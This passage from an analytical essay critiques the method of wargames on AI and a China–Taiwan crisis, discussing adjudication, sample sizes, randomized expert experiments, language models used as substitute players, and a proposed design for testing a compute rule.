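Many players in Intelligence Rising were much more comfortable playing Western governments and companies than Chinese ones. They grew more confident in all the roles over the years, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues doubt that confidence makes a portrayal more accurate. Players with technical backgrounds often concentrated on research breakthroughs, while those from policy or business paid more attention to governance or markets. A China team of engineers might therefore put everything into research because of their own backgrounds rather than anything about the Chinese government.

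Using players who know more about China helps, but less than one might hope. In August 2025, 25 experts, about half of whom specialized in the Chinese military or the Communist Party, spent two days at Syracuse University planning an attack on Taiwan from Beijing's point of view. *A Wargame to Take Taiwan, from China's Perspective* (Michaels and Williams, 2025) reports that most participants arrived sharing the common assumption that China would begin with a surprise strike on American forces. Once they had to plan the war themselves, they saw little sense in attacking the United States when it might otherwise stay out. In the scenario they found most plausible, China hits Taiwan's military with precision strikes while offering generous terms of surrender.

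Vermilion's *Struggling Through the Problem Set*, a point-by-point reply, calls this preference for gradual pressure "very Washington-centric". It argues that once China's leaders had decided on war, they would gain more by attacking with full force at the start, as it says China did in Korea in 1950, India in 1962 and Vietnam in 1979. It also takes the participants' interest in de-escalation as a sign that they lacked experience with China, and objects that none of them seem to have come from Taiwan.

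Vermilion is right to be suspicious of the result, although three land campaigns are an imperfect guide to an attack across a strait. The organizers had asked how much force would make Taiwan surrender without bringing in the United States. Any group that takes this question seriously is likely to settle on limited force. Michaels and Williams acknowledge that the participants had their own biases and may have overcorrected for American misunderstandings of China.

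The same doubt applies to the China teams in Intelligence Rising, which the game's facilitators describe as consistent and careful about safety. These traits may reflect real Chinese policy or how well-read Westerners imagine an authoritarian government. Adding Chinese players would help, although an official from Beijing might not feel free to play a reckless China in front of Americans. It would be easier to give groups in Boston, Singapore and Taipei the same China briefing and rules, and see whether they choose different moves.

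### Facilitators, fixed rules and single games

For about two centuries, people have argued about who should decide the outcome of a wargame. War Room says Prussian officers found the rules of Kriegsspiel, an early military wargame, so burdensome that they developed a free version, in which an experienced director judged the moves. Some then complained that nobody knew how to run it properly. Most AI exercises resemble the free version and have the same problem.

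In the Army War College's game, the faculty adjusted results to make students deal with particular situations, such as recovering a disabled ship. This is reasonable in a class, but it would spoil a study of the students' choices. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising also want to teach, and they describe themselves as similar in age, gender and academic affiliation. They would like other teams to design and run games on the same subject so that people can compare the results.

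Military analysts have shown how to adjudicate games without personal judgment. The Republic of Agora (2023) republished a report on 24 games about an invasion of Taiwan, all of which used the same rules, based partly on weapons data, to determine the results of combat. The designers played their most likely scenario three times, then changed assumptions to see how the outcome varied.

Fixed rules can still be wrong, as the nuclear game's combat models suggest. But if the rules favor one side by about the same amount in every game, a designer can compare games in which something else changed. When facilitators improvise, the bias may vary from game to game, and nobody can tell how much of a difference between two games comes from the players.

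Even with perfect rules, one game is very little evidence of how often something happens. If China teams in some exercise invade Taiwan a third of the time, a single game would have no invasion two times out of three, and three games in a row would have none about 30 percent of the time. The invasion rate in Intelligence Rising is also uncertain. If there were five invasions in 15 recent games, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the rate would be about 12 to 62 percent, assuming the groups who booked a game were typical of possible players.

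### The experiment with 214 experts

Researchers can also vary a game's conditions at random. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) divided 214 national security experts into 48 teams and had them all play American officials in a crisis with China. In the scenario, Chinese militia boats are harassing a US carrier group near Taiwan, and each team advises the president on whether and how to use a new AI-enabled defense system. The researchers told some teams that the system assessed threats correctly 70 to 85 percent of the time, and others 95 to 99 percent. They also varied how well the crew had trained with it.

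In the second move, the weapon has killed Chinese fishermen, whatever the team advised. Some teams then learn that China is asserting control over the sea and air around Taiwan. The others learn that China has condemned the attack but called for calm, and that its boats have pulled back from the carrier group.

Only China's posture had a detectable effect on what the human teams chose. The weapon's accuracy and the crew's training did not, which is a little surprising, since it seems risky to give control of a ship's guns to a system that misjudges up to 30 percent of threats. But the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. If the teams split evenly, each comparison had 24 teams per side. With that many, the chance of detecting a difference in how often teams chose an action reaches 80 percent only when the difference is at least about 40 percentage points.

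The experiment's results also depend heavily on how the researchers classified the moves. Teams that chose aggressive actions in the first move had a 0.94 probability of choosing aggressive action in the second, compared with 0.65 for teams that had chosen de-escalatory actions. The second figure is less alarming than it sounds because the list of aggressive actions includes gathering foreign intelligence and preserving the status quo. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that the classification is subjective and use it only to compare groups. Anyone studying China teams would have the same trouble classifying investments in TSMC, which CNAS grouped with punitive moves in the passage that Zafar quotes.

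The experiment can't show how a China team behaves, because no one played China. Its design would still suit that question well. A team's actions in the first move did not affect the second crisis, so all teams with the same version of China faced the same problem. Most AI wargames let the story diverge from the first turn, which makes them more fun but much harder to compare.

### AI players as substitutes

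Bringing together 214 experts is expensive, so language models are tempting as substitute players. When Lamparth and colleagues gave the crisis to three models, GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the humans did. GPT-4 matched the humans on 10 actions and GPT-4o on 9, so the more capable models were not better substitutes. Describing the simulated players as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the models' choices.

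These models are now old. The small GPT-5 model that Pham and colleagues tested in 2026 did change its behavior when they described a risk-seeking executive. But a model can respond to a description without acting as such a person would.

The errors don't all go in one direction either. Lamparth and colleagues found that the models could be more aggressive than people. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) compared a human and an AI National Security Council in another Taiwan crisis. In that game, the humans kept escalating, while the AI played defensively and tried to limit the confrontation. Researchers therefore can't correct the results by assuming that models are always too aggressive.

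In July 2026, an AI agent played Beijing against members of two US House committees. CSIS, the think tank that ran the exercise, says in its account, *Red Kraken*, that the agent had been trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. In the scenario, set in 2027, China has effectively quarantined Taiwan and wants to delay an American deployment by attacking transport networks. Each side divided tokens among ten targets, including ports, railways and logistics software. To win a target, a side needed three more tokens on it than its opponent.

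The exercise lasted three moves. The agent first concentrated on West Coast ports, then added logistics software and IT services, and finally attacked AI-enabled logistics software that the Americans had left undefended. CSIS concludes from the exercise that a trained agent can mimic Beijing effectively.

The token rule could have produced much of this behavior even if the agent knew nothing about China, because any attacker does best by attacking the targets the defender has neglected. The account describes the agent as responding to American defenses, so suppose that it could see them before attacking and that each side had 30 tokens. If the Americans put 3 on each of the ten targets, the agent needs 6 to win one and can win five. If they put 6 on each of five targets, the agent can take the other five with 3 tokens each and still have enough for a sixth.

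CSIS points to real Chinese hacking campaigns that resemble some of the agent's moves, which makes those moves plausible. To test whether the agent mimics Beijing, CSIS could rerun the exercise with an agent not trained on Chinese doctrine, and again with China specialists playing China. If all three attack the same targets, the training made little difference. The exercise has no rule for compute, so it doesn't show how China would act if it were short of chips. But an agent like this could be useful as a standard opponent, because many teams could play against the same simulated Beijing.

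### Finding options and making forecasts

Many designers would say that most of these complaints misunderstand what the games are for. Michaels and Williams value their game for "expanding imagination" and don't claim that it predicts what China will do. CNAS calls its single result "merely indicative" and recommends games for poorly understood problems because players can fail safely.

This is a good defense of a game meant to find options. If even one China team buys a stake in ASML, that shows somebody in that position might think of it, and it hardly matters that the player wasn't Chinese or that CNAS held only one game. An official can then check whether Dutch law would prevent the purchase. The invasions of Taiwan in Intelligence Rising were worth reporting for the same reason, even though nobody kept a proper count.

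The defense doesn't cover claims about what China is likely to do or what players usually do, because those need repeated games. It also leaves out how the rules limit the options players find. If no one plays a chip seller, a China team may never think of asking for a discount, and the designers may never notice the omission. Some options also stop looking clever once another team can respond. Vermilion objects that limited strikes on Taiwan could easily look like the opening of a full campaign, which a Taiwan team at Syracuse might have quickly pointed out.

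### How to test one compute rule

An experiment could isolate the effect of the compute rule by randomly assigning China teams to one of two versions of the same short game. Compute would be part of a single research score in one version and have its own stock and supply of new chips in the other. Everything else would stay the same, including the briefing, the six-turn length, and an American ban on chip sales in the first turn.

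The designers would have to make the ban equally painful in both versions. Otherwise the teams might react to how much they had lost and not to how the game represents it. With the invented numbers from the earlier example, where chips already on order keep arriving for two turns, the sums work out as follows:

| | One research score | Separate stock and supply |
|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 40 points | 40 units, plus 10 imported each turn |
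| Effect of the ban | Takes 9 points at once | Stops imports from turn 3 |
| Total over six turns without a ban | 240 | 450 |
| Total over six turns with a ban and no reply | 186 | 350 |
| Share lost | 22.5% | 22% |

The replies should also be worth about the same in both versions. In the earlier example, a factory and a stolen shipment each recover 60 of the 100 units lost over the six turns, although the stolen chips arrive sooner. In the version with one score, the designers could award 5 points at once for either reply, which recovers 30 of the 54 points lost. The versions then differ mainly in that only one has a supply of chips that takes time to cut off or rebuild. If single scores encourage theft and force, those moves should be more common in the version with one score.

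The American side should follow a script so that every team faces the same opponent, and the script should include conditions for accepting a deal so that bargaining remains possible. Teams would write their first reply in their own words before seeing any list of actions. A computer would apply a table of outcomes that the designers had already prepared. Each facilitator would run both versions. Afterward, two people who didn't know which version a team had played would sort its moves into building, buying or recruiting, stealing, seizing or blockading, sabotaging, and bargaining. Each team should play only once, because players would carry lessons from one version into the other.

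The number of teams needed depends on how large an effect the designers want to detect. If a third of teams choose theft or force in one version and two-thirds do in the other, about 35 teams per version would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. That is 70 teams, or 280 people in teams of four. If the rates are one-third in one version and half in the other, the same chance of detection requires roughly 136 teams per version. An experiment that large would be hard to organize, but 70 teams is realistic. Lamparth and colleagues managed 48 teams, and Girven counted 52 of RAND's two-hour games in about a year.

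The designers could also use the same 70 teams to test the effect of the briefing. In each version, half the teams would read that second place is acceptable as long as China keeps its independence, and the other half would read that second place is as bad as losing a war. Each briefing would go to equal numbers of teams from both versions, so all 70 teams would count toward both comparisons. The designers would need many more teams to learn whether the two effects reinforce each other.

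If theft and force are about equally common under both compute rules but much more common when second place means ruin, the single score is probably not the main reason China teams stole and invaded in Intelligence Rising. The game's designers could then keep the chip rules and change what a team gets for coming second.
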